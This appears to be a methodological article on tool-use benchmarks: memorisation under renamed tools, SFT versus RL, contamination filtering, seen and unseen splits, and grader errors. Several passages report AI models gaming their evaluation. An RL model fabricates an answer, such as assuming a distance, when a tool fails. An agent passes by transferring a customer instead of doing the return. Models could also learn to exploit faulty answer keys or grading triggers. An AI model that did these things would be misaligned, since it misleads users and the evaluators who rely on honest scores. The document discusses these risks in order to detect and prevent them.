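One objection to these tests is that a tool's name is part of its documentation. The name `get_forecast` indicates what the tool does, so we should expect any model to do somewhat worse when the tool is renamed `Tool_a2fb`, whether or not it has memorised the original name.

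Tool and argument names can carry a lot of information, as *Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) shows. The benchmark turns questions about databases into tool-use tasks, and the paper tests general models that were not finetuned for it. In one version, nearly every question has its own tool with a specific description, such as returning the ratio of free school meals in a county. Replacing all the tool and argument names with numbered placeholders lowered the completion rate by only about 3%. In the other two versions, where the tools perform general operations such as filtering and sorting, the completion rate fell to almost zero.

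Scores couldn't fall far in those two versions, since no model had completed more than 17% of the tasks with the original names. Memorisation is an unlikely reason for the collapse. The description of `sort_data_ascending`, for example, doesn't mention the direction, so replacing the name removes the only indication of which way the tool sorts. A test with random names is therefore fair only if the descriptions contain all the information that was in the original names.

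The base model's loss from the same change is the natural baseline, for the same reason that the adjusted gap subtracts a reference model's gap. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, random names lowered the base model's accuracy by 6.9 points, the SFT model's by 17.1 and the RL model's by 5.3. Measured in points, SFT made the model more dependent on names. But the base model started with only 29.3 points, and it kept 76% of its accuracy while the SFT model kept 79%, so SFT made little difference when the loss is measured as a proportion.

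Neither measure is clearly better, because the share of accuracy kept may also favour a weak model. The tasks a weak model can solve are probably short, so fewer of them will involve the renamed tool. The fairest comparison would use only tasks that both models solved before the change.

The new discount, the familiar name with a new description, the medical setting and the reversed lookups all lowered the SFT model's score more than the base model's, both in points and proportionally. Only the reversed lookups lowered the RL model's score more than the base model's on both measures.

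The best answer to the objection is a change that removes no information. Lv and colleagues inserted a stray "1" into the name of the ticket tool, making it `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`. The base model lost 0.1 points and the RL model 0.5, but the SFT model lost 15.3, almost exactly what it lost when a random string replaced the same name. The SFT model had evidently learned to write that particular name. It hadn't memorised every name as rigidly, since inserting "the" or "for" into the names of two other tools lowered its score by less than a point each.

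### Whether longer finetuning makes models more brittle

Lv and colleagues conclude that robustness declines as training continues, but their own figures for SFT only partly support this. In their summary table, the SFT model's accuracy in the test with a familiar name is furthest below its accuracy on the unchanged tasks after 200 training steps, when it is 67.7% lower (about 44 points). After 800 steps, it is 50.4% lower (about 41 points). These figures apply only to the ticket tool.

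Averaged over all three tools, the SFT model kept 53% of its accuracy after 200 steps and 61% after 800, but the share fell for two of the tools. When Lv and colleagues changed the description of the distance tool, it fell from 78% to 63%. With the stray "1" in the ticket tool's name, it fell from 98% after 200 steps to 73% after 400, then rose to 81%.

The conclusion fits RL better than SFT. In the test with a familiar name, the RL model kept 89% of its accuracy after 40 steps but only 75% after 280. With SFT, most of the drop in this test came early. The base model kept 71% of its accuracy, and the SFT model was already down to 53% after 200 steps.

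Stopping training early wouldn't have helped either model. The SFT model's average score on the altered tasks rose from 34.7% to 49.8% between 200 and 800 steps, and the RL model's rose from 48.2% to 68.7% between 40 and 280 steps. Both models improved more slowly on the altered tasks than on the original ones.

Testing a single saved version of a model can also be misleading. With reversed lookups, the SFT model scored between 13% and 17% after 200, 400 and 600 steps, below the base model's 20.2%. The last version, saved after 800 steps, scored 39.7%. Lv and colleagues don't explain the jump.

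### SFT compared with RL

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu and colleagues found that RL generalised better than SFT, but they did not study tool use. Lv and colleagues' results mostly agree with theirs. The RL model kept more of its accuracy than the SFT model after every change to names, descriptions and setting.

Lv and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what each method rewards. In SFT, the model copies recorded runs in which every call succeeds, so it never has to respond to a failed one. In RL, a model that ignores an error message is likely to get the answer wrong and lose the reward. This fits how the models behaved when a tool's error message named another tool to use. The RL model switched almost every time, while the SFT model often repeated the failed call or carried on as if it had succeeded.

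The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the training method. The learning rate was 30 times higher for SFT than for RL, so SFT may have changed the model more for that reason. Lv and colleagues also updated all the model's weights, and a gentler method such as LoRA might have done less damage.

RL didn't help with everything. With reversed lookups, both finetuned models kept 48% of their accuracy. When a tool returned nothing and the model had to try another one, the base and SFT models kept 67% and the RL model kept 68%. The finetuned models still got many more of these tasks right, but neither form of training made the model better at noticing a silent failure.

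Both models also did badly when an essential tool failed and no other tool could replace it. The correct response is to tell the user that the task can't be done, which the base model did 12.2% of the time and the SFT model 0.2%. The RL model often acknowledged that the tool was unavailable and then made up an answer. In one case it proposed assuming a distance of about 10,000 metres. Every training task had an answer, so RL had never rewarded the model for giving up.

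Models trained with RL can also depend heavily on how their tools are defined. *AdaReasoner* (Song, Sun et al., 2026) tested two such models on V*, a benchmark that requires finding small details in images. With its original tool definitions, DeepEyes scored 90.1%. With new definitions, it scored 67.5% and hardly called any tools. PixelReasoner fell from 84.3% to 53.4%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no such training, scored 55.0% with the new tools and 63.4% without any. It has no equivalent drop because it had not learned any set of definitions through tool training. Other differences in the test set-up may explain part of the two drops, but the drops are so large that RL alone seems unlikely to protect a model from memorising its tools.

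### Training with changed names

If models memorise names because the names never change in training, changing them should help. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2025) did this for a family of small models called Hammer in *Robust Function-Calling for On-Device Language Models via Function Masking*. Before each pass through the training data, they picked a third of the examples and replaced the function and parameter names with random strings of letters and digits. They made the same replacements in the correct answers and moved the parameters' default values into the descriptions. For these examples, the model could find the right function only by using the descriptions.

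They compared Hammer with xLAM, a model that others had finetuned on mostly the same data without masking. With the original names, Hammer solved 228 of 294 tasks from the Seal-Tools benchmark and xLAM solved 187. With random names for all functions and parameters, Hammer solved 212 and xLAM 133, a loss of 7% against 29%. (The paper is inconsistent about which sizes of the two models these figures describe.)

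xLAM solved 39 fewer tasks when only the parameter names changed, compared with 13 fewer when only the function names did. When both changed, most of the additional errors were refusals, in which xLAM wrongly answered that no function fitted the request. These rose from 37 to 70. The total score doesn't distinguish these refusals from choices of the wrong function.

This comparison doesn't include a base model, and Hammer was also trained on 7,500 extra examples in which none of the functions fitted. A second comparison gives a better idea of how much masking helps when functions have ordinary names. Lin and colleagues finetuned Qwen2-7B without masking on the same 60,000 examples as xLAM, and its average F1 score on a set of outside benchmarks rose from 59.8 to 74.5. With masking and the extra examples, it reached 76.2. For two smaller models, masking and the extra examples added 1.5 and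 2.4 points. So most of what the models learned from ordinary finetuning carried over to other benchmarks, even though they had also come to rely on names.

Masking can hurt performance when the test comes from the same source as the training data. Lin and colleagues trained a small model on Seal-Tools with different shares of masked examples. With a very high share, the model learned more slowly on Seal-Tools but did better on API-Bank. Remembering names helps on a benchmark that keeps using them, so the method that transfers worse may score higher on the benchmark's own test split, as happened with MatchTIR on AppWorld's familiar applications. Lin and colleagues also warn that masking can do harm when descriptions lack detail, because the model then has neither the name nor a good description to go by.

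Song and colleagues took the idea further in AdaReasoner. They gave tools and parameters random names and had another language model reword the descriptions. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SFT and then RL to use image tools, such as tools for pointing to an object or cropping a picture. In the test, all the tools had new definitions but did the same things as before. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on VSP, which involves planning routes through pictures, and on a set of jigsaw puzzles.

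| Training | VSP | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 45.7 |
| SFT and RL with fixed definitions | 28.0 | 59.2 |
| Randomised definitions in SFT only | 47.3 | 90.6 |
| Randomised definitions in SFT and RL | 78.9 | 83.5 |

With fixed definitions, training did not improve performance on VSP, although the RL data included VSP tasks. The SFT data contained only jigsaw puzzles, so the VSP results reflect both the lack of VSP tasks in SFT and the new tool definitions in the test. The jigsaw results are easier to interpret because both training stages included jigsaws. More variation did not always help there: randomising the definitions in SFT raised the jigsaw score by 31 points, but randomising them in RL too lowered it by 7 points.

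Lv and colleagues tried a broader remedy for SFT, replacing 30% of the training data with perturbed examples. Some had reworded tool names and descriptions. In others, a tool returned an unexpected message and the model had to recover, or a tool failed permanently and the model had to refuse. After 800 steps, the full mixture reduced the loss in the ticket tool's familiar-name test from 50.4% to 4.1%. Rewording alone reduced it to 14.9%, and the recovery examples alone reduced it to 30.1%, even though they didn't involve misleading descriptions. The share of correct refusals rose from 0.2% to 99.6%.

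The distinction between seen and unseen items also applies to the kinds of change in these results. The training data included refusals after a fatal error, which is what the refusal test requires, so the 99.6% result is weak evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar kind of failure. None of the perturbations Lv and colleagues describe kept a familiar name and gave it a new meaning, so the improvement on the test that did so is better evidence that the model had learned to use descriptions. Refusal examples also carry a risk, as the stock refusals in EffectWorld's training data showed.

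It is uncertain whether perturbed data helps with reversed lookups. The summary table lists a reduction in loss from 28.0% to 9.8% under that heading. But its figures there for the base model and ordinary SFT match the detailed results for the medical setting at every stage of training, not those for reversed lookups, so the improvement probably belongs to the medical test. If so, the paper has no tested remedy for reversed lookups, the change that hurt both SFT and RL the most.

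## How to build a seen and unseen split

Researchers have to plan a seen and unseen split before training starts, because once a model has trained on every instance, none are left for the unseen group. A perturbation test, by contrast, can be run on a finished model. The order of the steps matters because each depends on earlier choices.

1. State the claim that the score should support.
2. Choose the unit to hold out: the instance, the tool, the category or the application.
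3. Group instances that are too similar to separate.
4. Assign whole groups to the seen or unseen side at random.
5. Remove anything else from the training data that gives away the unseen side.
6. Verify the split on the final training file.
7. Release the identifiers of the instances on each side.

### The claim and the unit

Holding out instances is enough for a company that will keep using the same tools. A company that adds tools every month should hold out tools. This means removing every training example that mentions a held-out tool or labels it as correct, as STUN-Bench does. A developer who plans to sell the model to companies that use different software should hold out whole applications.

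The choice of which unit to hold out can change the result a lot. Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything*, had language models build more than 12,000 tasks in 200 programs, such as spreadsheets and medical image viewers, for agents that work with a mouse and keyboard. They trained a small model on tasks from a quarter of the programs, then tested it on new tasks in both those programs and the others. Its average score, out of 100, rose from 16.7 to 24.2 in the programs it had trained on but only from 12.3 to 14.1 in the others. A developer who held out only tasks would have reported a gain of 7.5 points, about four times the 1.8-point gain in programs the model had not trained on.

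Larger units make for a stricter test but a less precise one, because a benchmark has far fewer applications than instances.

### Grouping related instances

Splitting a benchmark instance by instance will put near copies on both sides. The usual remedy is to find the near copies first and keep them together. Aggarwal and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of tasks from the same program and rate their similarity from 1 to 8. A 3 means the tasks share some steps but have different goals, a 4 means knowing how to do one would directly help with the other, and a 6 means they are duplicates. A 7 or 8 means one task contains the other. The method links every pair rated 4 or higher. Tasks connected by a chain of links form a group (a connected component), and each group goes entirely into training or entirely into test.

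The model rated 434,699 pairs, and 2,847 of them (0.65%) scored 4 or higher. This produced 10,618 groups, of which 94.3% contained a single task. The final split has 9,720 training tasks and 2,500 test tasks, and a program confirmed that no linked pair has one task in each set.

An invented example with six requests for the weather tool `get_forecast(city, date)` shows why the chains matter.

| Task | Request | Too similar to |
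|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Will it rain in Lisbon on Saturday?" | 2, 3 |
| 2 | "Do I need an umbrella in Lisbon this Saturday?" | 1, 3 |
| 3 | "Will Lisbon or Porto be drier on Saturday?" | 1, 2, 4 |
| 4 | "Will it rain in Porto on Saturday?" | 3 |
| 5 | "How hot will Nairobi be on Tuesday?" | none |
| 6 | "Which of the next five days will be coldest in Oslo?" | none |

Task 3 needs the calls from tasks 1 and 4. The developer has decided that tasks 1 and 4 are different requests, but both are linked to task 3, so tasks 1 to 4 form one group. Tasks 5 and 6 each form their own group. If the developer ignored the groups, tasks 1 and 4 could end up in training and task 3 in test, and the model would already have trained on both calls it needs.

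Keeping groups whole makes it harder to divide the tasks evenly. Here the most balanced split is four tasks against two. Dropping task 3 would break up the large group and allow a split of three against two. In a large benchmark, a few tasks like this can link hundreds of others into one group, so it helps to look for them before accepting a very large group.

The threshold matters even more. Of the pairs that Aggarwal and colleagues compared, 98.2% scored exactly 3. If they had linked pairs at 3, nearly all the tasks in a program would have formed one group, and they would have held out whole programs rather than individual tasks. Their scale also suits long tasks better than single calls. Knowing how to request a forecast for Lisbon directly helps with requesting one for Nairobi, so a strict judge could give almost any two forecast requests a 4. For simple tools, the judge's instructions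 have to define what counts as a new request.

Comparing tasks only within a program took far fewer ratings than comparing every pair, which would have taken about 75 million. But it can miss the same task in two similar programs, such as Excel and LibreOffice Calc. Known relationships, such as a shared template, source document or simulated customer, can link instances with less work than a language model's ratings. AppWorld already labels its families of variants as scenarios.

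### Assigning exposure at random

Many published comparisons use a benchmark's existing training and test splits. These splits often differ in more than whether the model has seen them. The developers may have filtered only the training tasks, as Qin and colleagues did for ToolBench, or written the test tasks later and with more care.

Choosing the finetuning instances at random avoids this problem. The researcher draws one pool of instances, applies every quality filter to the whole pool, and divides it into groups. The researcher then tosses a coin for each group to assign it to either the finetuning data or the unseen set, so the two sets differ only by chance. If the claim is about new tools, the researcher tosses the coin for each tool instead and keeps all of that tool's requests in the same set.

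The researcher also trains a control model without either half, replacing the missing instances with ordinary examples. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026), for example, uses the same number of training examples for the clean model as for the contaminated one, and takes all of the clean model's examples from OpenOrca, a public collection of instructions. The experiment also varies how often each leaked item occurs (one, three or five times), which can show whether the effect grows with exposure.

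A coin toss can still split a small pool into unequal halves, as happened with Qwen3-8B and the MuSR mysteries. Researchers can reduce such differences with a method from clinical trials. They pair groups that have the same size, need the same tools and are about equally hard for the base model, then toss a coin to decide which group in each pair is seen.

Balancing the splits by a fixed rule is riskier than assigning groups at random. *Gym-Anything* states in its main text that its groups went to training or test at random, but its appendix describes a procedure that starts with the largest group and adds each group to whichever split is furthest from its target size. This keeps near copies together just as well, but a group's size then influences which split it joins, and large groups may contain easier or more common tasks.

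The drawback of random exposure is that the measured model trains on only half the pool. A developer can train the released model on all of it afterwards, but the measurement then describes the training method rather than the released model. Outsiders who study a finished model can't randomise exposure, so they have to use the existing splits and subtract the base model's gap between them.

### Finding what leaks

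Grouping protects only against near copies within the pool. The rest of the finetuning data, often a mixture of public collections, may also contain copies of the pool's instances, which would contaminate both the unseen half and the control run.

The simplest filter looks for exact copies, ignoring capitals and spacing, but it misses a copy with even one word changed. An n-gram filter flags two texts that share a run of n words, commonly 13, so it can catch a copied passage in an otherwise different text. It suits long documents better than tool requests, which can be too short. "Will it rain in Lisbon on Saturday?" has only seven words, so a 13-word filter can't flag even an exact copy of it. In tau-bench, all the retail prompts contain the same policy, so an n-gram filter that compared whole prompts would flag every pair.

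An embedding filter compares texts by meaning and could match the umbrella question to the rain question. But texts on the same topic also have similar embeddings. When Spiesberger and colleagues examined pairs with a similarity above 0.8, 60% to 85% were semantic duplicates, depending on the benchmark and the exact similarity. They also found duplicates below 0.8. Any cut-off will therefore delete harmless examples, miss duplicates, or both.

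For this reason, the researchers used embeddings only to find candidates and had a language model judge each pair. Checking more candidates finds many more duplicates. Only 28.4% of CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, but 75.9% had one among the 100 closest matches in each training dataset. On 190 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, the model recognised at least 96% of the equivalent or identical tasks. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which one task contained the other, and it wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates.

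They then ran standard filters on the duplicates they had confirmed. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each filter would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 50 matching characters (GPT-4) | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| 13 matching words (GPT-3) | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| Embeddings designed for code, similarity of at least 0.8 | not run | 0.20 |
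| All filters combined, including two others | 10.87 | 0.57 |

No single filter removed more than about 6.5% of the duplicates, and all of them together missed almost 90%. These figures probably understate how well the filters work. Olmo's developers had already cleaned the data, so many of the easy cases were presumably gone. Spiesberger and colleagues also defined duplicates more broadly than most filters are designed to catch. Still, if a 13-word filter finds nothing, the developer has ruled out little more than long verbatim copies.

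In tool-use benchmarks, a program can also check for duplicates by comparing the reference calls instead of the requests, which takes almost no extra work. The rain question and the umbrella question share no run of words longer than "in Lisbon", but both need `get_forecast` with the same city and date. This check would miss duplicates whose reference calls use different tools for the same purpose, so it can only supplement the others.

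### What developers checked in 2026

Some developers still rely on text matching alone. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for runs of eight tokens (words or parts of words) from 208 benchmarks. The most affected dataset had matches in only 0.026% of its documents, but this kind of search can't measure how many reworded items remain.

In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated 13,565 tasks for training agents that work in a command-line terminal. They found no 13-token sequence shared between their task descriptions and those of Terminal-Bench 2.0 or a lighter set, TB-Lite, but they report no check for reworded tasks. They also used TB-Lite scores to choose which saved version of each model to report, so TB-Lite influenced the result even though the check found none of its tasks in the training data. Reserving a third group of instances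 for such choices prevents the unseen group from influencing them.

In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks for terminal agents with 3,251 test items from 12 benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and tau2-bench, and found no shared run of 13 words. They then selected the most similar pairs by shared short phrases, shared formulas and overlapping vocabulary. They gave a language model the full text of 190 such pairs, and it classified none as a copy or a close paraphrase.

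The review's weak point is its choice of pairs. There are about 5 million possible pairs, and Zou and colleagues took at most about 20 from each benchmark instead of taking some for each test item. For GSM8K's 1,319 problems, the language model read 15 pairs. At least 3,061 of the 3,251 test items can't have been in any pair it read. The selection also depended on wording, so it could have missed a thorough paraphrase. The conclusion may well be right, since the training tasks are long professional assignments and the wording overlaps were tiny, but the review adds less evidence than its number of benchmarks suggests.

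*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a more thorough procedure. It removes text that a whole dataset shares, then scores overlap using runs of 8 and 13 words and embeddings of short passages. For every benchmark question, it selects at least the 20 closest training examples. Claude Opus 4.6 judges those that pass a minimum similarity, and the developers remove the ones it rates as seriously contaminated. Duplicates that score below the minimum stay in the training data.

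However a leak is found, the developer has to remove everything derived from the leaked data. *TrajLong* (2026), which turns recorded agent runs into question-and-answer examples, discards a run and all its examples if the filter flags any one of them. Removing training examples is also better than removing test instances, because deleting test instances can change the test's difficulty.

### Verifying the split

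The developer should also test the filter, for example by rewording 50 test instances, hiding them in the training data, and counting how many the filter finds. If it finds 20, its miss rate for that kind of rewording is about 60%, so a report of no matches doesn't rule out reworded test instances in the training data. The final check should use the file that the model will train on, because scripts and documentation may describe an earlier version.

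A split can also fail in the opposite way, when the training and test tasks are so different that training could not have helped. *GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that improvement on test tasks nearly identical to the training tasks may come from memory, while a lack of improvement on unrelated tasks doesn't show whether the model can learn.

Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark to avoid both. It has 24 groups of ten office tasks, and each group shares a simulated business system, such as a customer database. They broke each business's procedures into small rules that no model could know in advance, such as which customers take priority or when an invoice expires. In each group, five training tasks each reveal some of these rules, and five test tasks require them in new combinations. A test task might need the priority rule and a blacklist rule together, although no training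 task did. An agent can't pass by repeating a training answer, but the training tasks give it the chance to learn everything it needs.

A group entered the benchmark only if an agent scored roughly 40% to 60% on the test tasks without training, improved by about 10 to 30 points after studying worked answers to the training tasks, and stayed below 80%. In the main experiment, agents studied worked answers and wrote notes for later use, without changing their weights, and gained between 5 and 16 points. These gains are a poor estimate of how much agents learn from ordinary tasks, because the selection excluded groups in which studying didn't help. The selection is still useful for interpreting a failure to improve.

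A model given all the rules and the worked answers scored 91.6%, which confirms that most of the test tasks were solvable. The same check works for tool use. If a model fails a held-out task even with the relevant rule in its prompt, the task is unsuitable for measuring what the model learned.

One of their experiments shows how an unrelated split could mislead. Notes from finance tasks improved an agent's score on other finance tasks but lowered its score on tasks with a stock and order system by 5 points. A researcher who saw only the second result could have concluded that the agent had learned nothing.

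The last step is to release the split as a list of instance identifiers, so that others can repeat the overlap checks and train their own control runs. The list should come with the group labels, the random seed and the benchmark's version. The version is needed because a corrected task may keep its old identifier. A hash, or short digital fingerprint, of each instance's text would reveal such changes.

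### Generating the test afterwards

Some researchers create test instances only when they need them, so they don't have to search for leaks. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) presents FuncBenchGen, a program that writes new tools and tasks for every evaluation. It first creates a hidden graph of which function needs which other function's output. Then it gives the functions random names, such as `func_yep`, and fills in random three-digit values. The model gets the list of functions and a few starting values, and must find an order of calls that produces the target value. A function returns the right value if all its inputs are right, and a random wrong value otherwise.

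No model can have memorised these answers, and the researcher can set the difficulty exactly. In 2025, GPT-5 solved 72.5% of the tasks that needed 5 functions and 15.0% of those that needed 20. It also did worse when the list included irrelevant functions that accepted values from the relevant ones.

FuncBenchGen's functions do nothing meaningful, and the model connects them by matching labelled types, so a high score doesn't show that it can use a real service's documentation or follow a shop's policy. The benchmark also has no training split, and Maekawa and colleagues tested no finetuned models, so their results can't show how much finetuning inflates a score.

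New instances would also soon stop being a fair test if developers trained on the generator's output. The code is public, so anyone can generate unlimited practice tasks. A model could learn how the generator builds its puzzles and solve new ones without getting better with real tools, much as Olmo 3 improved on unseen mysteries from MuSR but not on another set of detective stories. A generator is more useful as a source of instances for the random design. It can produce seen and unseen halves of any size from the same settings, but a control benchmark with real tools is still needed to show whether the gain carries over.

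## How to report the results

A careful split is of little use if the developer publishes only one pooled score. The table shows how to report the groups separately for a model finetuned on a benchmark's training split. The numbers are invented, and each score is the percentage of requests the model completed.

| | Seen instances | Unseen instances, trained tools | Unseen tools |
|---|---|---|---|
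| Base model | 40 | 41 | 38 |
| Control run | 48 | 48 | 45 |
| Finetuned model | 92 | 70 | 52 |
| Finetuned model's lift over the control run, in points | 44 | 22 | 7 |

On unseen tools, the finetuned model beats the control run by 7 points and the base model by 14. It trained on neither those tools nor those requests, so this gain carries over to new tools. On new requests for trained tools, its lead over the control run is 22 points, so practice with the tools adds another 15. On seen instances the lead is 44 points, and the additional 22 depend on having trained on those exact requests.

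This calculation assumes that the three groups are equally hard, or at least that the same help would raise their scores equally. The control run's similar scores (48, 48 and 45) make that plausible. The calculation also assumes that the effects add up, which they may not. A model that can recall the whole call for a seen request doesn't need to know anything about the tool, so memory alone might have produced most of the 44 points. The 22 points measure only what memory adds for a model that already knows the tools. The calculation also assumes that the 100% ceiling doesn't limit any of the scores.

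### What to publish with the table

A reader can't judge these scores without knowing how the developer produced them. The next table lists what to publish, again with invented entries.

| Item | Example | What it helps a reader rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items and tools in each group | 300 requests per group; 100 trained tools and 100 unseen ones | A result that rests on a handful of tools |
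| Intervals clustered by tool | Lift on unseen tools: 7 points, 95% interval about 0 to 14 | A lift due to the particular tools and requests in the test |
| Repeated runs | Three training runs, each tested four times, with every score listed | One lucky run |
| The exclusion rule and the identifiers it removed | Every example that calls, labels or describes an unseen tool; 1,240 identifiers | "Unseen" tools that appeared in training |
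| The overlap check and its threshold | A language model judged all pairs with a similarity of at least 0.8; the check found 41 of 50 planted paraphrases | Most reworded copies of test items |
| A control benchmark | Lift over the control run: 3 points | A gain confined to one benchmark's format and conventions |
| The grader's version and the share of runs it graded | One version for all three models; 99% graded | A difference that comes from the grader |
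| A headline figure without seen instances | 70 for trained tools, 52 for new ones | A headline raised by memorised answers |

The interval in the second row assumes a correlation of 0.3 between results for the same tool and 0.5 between the two models' results on the same request. Even with 300 requests, the lift on unseen tools, which matters most to anyone with new tools, is barely distinguishable from zero.

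A company that will keep the same tools can use the score of 70 as its headline result, while one that will add tools needs the score of 52. Averaging the three groups would give 71, which is higher than either score.

Published averages sometimes include seen tasks. *Trajectory2Gym* labels tau-bench's airline results "seen-task" in its main results table but still counts them as half of its tau-bench average. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that average rose by 23 points, while the retail score alone rose by 17. The airline tasks may simply have had more room for improvement. Still, readers who want a figure without seen tasks have to work it out from the separate columns.

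Chakraborty and colleagues give similar advice to researchers who use STUN-Bench to study agents that share records of past requests. They ask researchers to make exclusions at both the request and tool levels, release the excluded identifiers, and report results separately for held-out and familiar tools. One of their experiments shows why separate results matter. With the retriever trained on STUN-Bench's pool, they reserved three of the five shortlist places for tools found by their descriptions and gave the other two to shared records. Compared with using descriptions alone, accuracy rose from 68.7% to 72.3% on held-out tools but fell from 70.6% to 67.6% on the other requests. Pooled over all 729 requests, the two systems differ by only about 0.2 points, so a single score would have shown almost no effect.

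They also recommend fitting a simple word-overlap classifier on the same training data. On STUN-Bench's requests that don't rely solely on held-out tools, their classifier picked a correct tool 63.7% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the language model with the general-purpose retriever and reserved places. A finetuned model that chooses tools no better than such a classifier may have learned little more than which words go with which tool. The classifier can't fill in arguments, so the fair comparison is with the model's choice of tool, not its overall score.

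The same classifier can check the split, because it has no labelled examples of held-out tools and so must score exactly zero on requests for them. Chakraborty and colleagues confirm this zero score in code on every run.

### Errors in the grader

All these figures depend on the grader being right. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, compared graders' verdicts with those of human experts on four tool-use benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, LiveMCPBench and MCP-Atlas, use a language model as the grader. They test agents on large collections of tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Three experts read the complete record of each run and settled their disagreements by discussion.

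| Benchmark | Grader | Tasks checked | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench retail | Database comparison and checks of the replies | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Language model | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL-v4 | Comparison of calls and of the simulator's state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Language model | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| Total | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

The audit used only one model per benchmark, and another model could trigger different errors. Vaghasiya and colleagues also present a benchmark of their own as the better alternative, so they had an interest in finding faults. But other evidence also points to frequent errors. The *Benchmark* page for the original tau-bench airline tasks on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) lists 24 of the 50 as having known faults in their grading or specification.

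In one tau2-bench task, a customer cancels two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The remaining two cost 402 and 306 dollars, and the model correctly answered 708. The grader failed it because the reply did not contain "1628", a total that includes the cancelled reservations. (Vaghasiya and colleagues count this among the retail tasks, although it is about flights, so their retail figure may cover more than one domain.)

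A flawed answer key like this can create a gap between seen and unseen scores. A model finetuned on the reference solution may learn to reply "1628" and pass. RL can have the same effect, because the checker rewards only attempts that contain the wrong number. Suppose 7% of a benchmark's keys reject the right answer, which is about the share of tau2-bench tasks on which the audit found a correct run marked as a failure. A model that handles every unseen task correctly would score 93% on those tasks, but it could score 100% on seen tasks if it had memorised their faulty keys. The 7-point gap would come from memorised mistakes, and after the keys were corrected, the model would score lower on seen tasks than on unseen ones.

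Random errors have the opposite effect and hide part of a gap. If p is the true success rate, a the share of successes that the grader rejects and b the share of failures that it accepts, then

observed score = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p)

If a and b are the same for both groups, each measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − b. With both at 10%, a true gap of 22 points would appear as 17.6.

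Faults that recur across tasks are harder to notice, since a model can learn to exploit them on unseen instances too. In another task from the audit, a customer wanted to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a human without returning anything and still passed, because the reference also left the database unchanged. If many tasks had this fault, a finetuned model could learn to transfer customers whenever it was unsure. Its scores on seen and unseen tasks would both rise, and only a control benchmark with a different grader would reveal the problem.

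Language-model judges also make scores unstable. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same model on LiveMCPBench 23 times and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Some of that variation comes from the model, but the judge also writes new grading criteria for each task in every run. Even if finetuning had no effect, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 7.6 points, so one run each of the control and finetuned models could not establish a 7-point gain.

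A grader may also fail to run. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, re-examined HAL's results on tau-bench's airline tasks. One general-purpose agent program trailed a program written for tau-bench by 13 points on the 41 tasks that involve the database. Only 51% of the general-purpose program's conversations ended in a way that triggered grading, and HAL recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded them all, the gap closed. Finetuning on a benchmark's own conversations could teach a model to end them in a way that triggers grading, which would raise its score without improving its service.

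The base model, control run and finetuned model also need to be scored with the same version of the grader. Release 1.0.0 of tau2-bench changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. When Liu regraded 800 saved conversations under the new criteria, 77 verdicts changed, and individual models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points. A finetuned model's score may be especially sensitive to such changes if the model has learned the old answers. According to the tau2-bench project page, the corrections in tau3-bench include removing wrong expected actions.

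Saved test runs can leak answers as well. Tau-bench's grader checks a result by carrying out the reference actions, and in 68% of HAL's 2,334 public airline records, those actions appear among the agent's own. In 58 records, the agent called no tools, but the record contains the complete reference solution. Anyone who finetunes a model on these records may be training it on test answers. HAL now warns users to remove the reference actions first, but the files are unchanged.

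Test tasks can also leak through examples in the prompt. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes an agent program from tau-bench's own repository whose examples included test tasks. The HAL team found this by analysing the logs and removed the results in December 2025, according to the leaderboard's *TAU-bench Airline* page. An exclusion rule should therefore cover saved runs and prompts as well as the training split.

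### What leaderboards and model reports disclose

The published submission instructions for the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard (BFCL) and tau2-bench do not require developers to disclose what a model was trained on. BFCL's *How to Add New Models* requires the model's name, developer, licence, web page and the code that connects it to the test, and the model must be publicly accessible. A developer who had trained on BFCL's own tools, as Xu and colleagues did, would not have to mention it.

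The tau2-bench documentation for version 0.2.0 of the leaderboard requires results on every task in all three domains, with the same model settings throughout. The requested details include the model's name, organisation and a contact address, but not whether the model was trained on the official training split, even though every entry must include results on that split's tasks.

The leaderboard is more open about how developers run the tests. Sierra's *𝜏-Bench leaderboard*, an announcement by the company behind the benchmark, promises prompts, settings, code and complete conversations for each entry. Entries with conversations are marked "verified", which means that someone has independently confirmed the reported results. A model with a verified entry may still have trained on the tasks. If the developer names those tasks, readers can use the conversations to calculate the score on the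 rest.

Without a rule, developers decide how much to disclose. Marie (2026) complains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that companies launching models often publish agent scores with very little information about the prompts, tools or harness.

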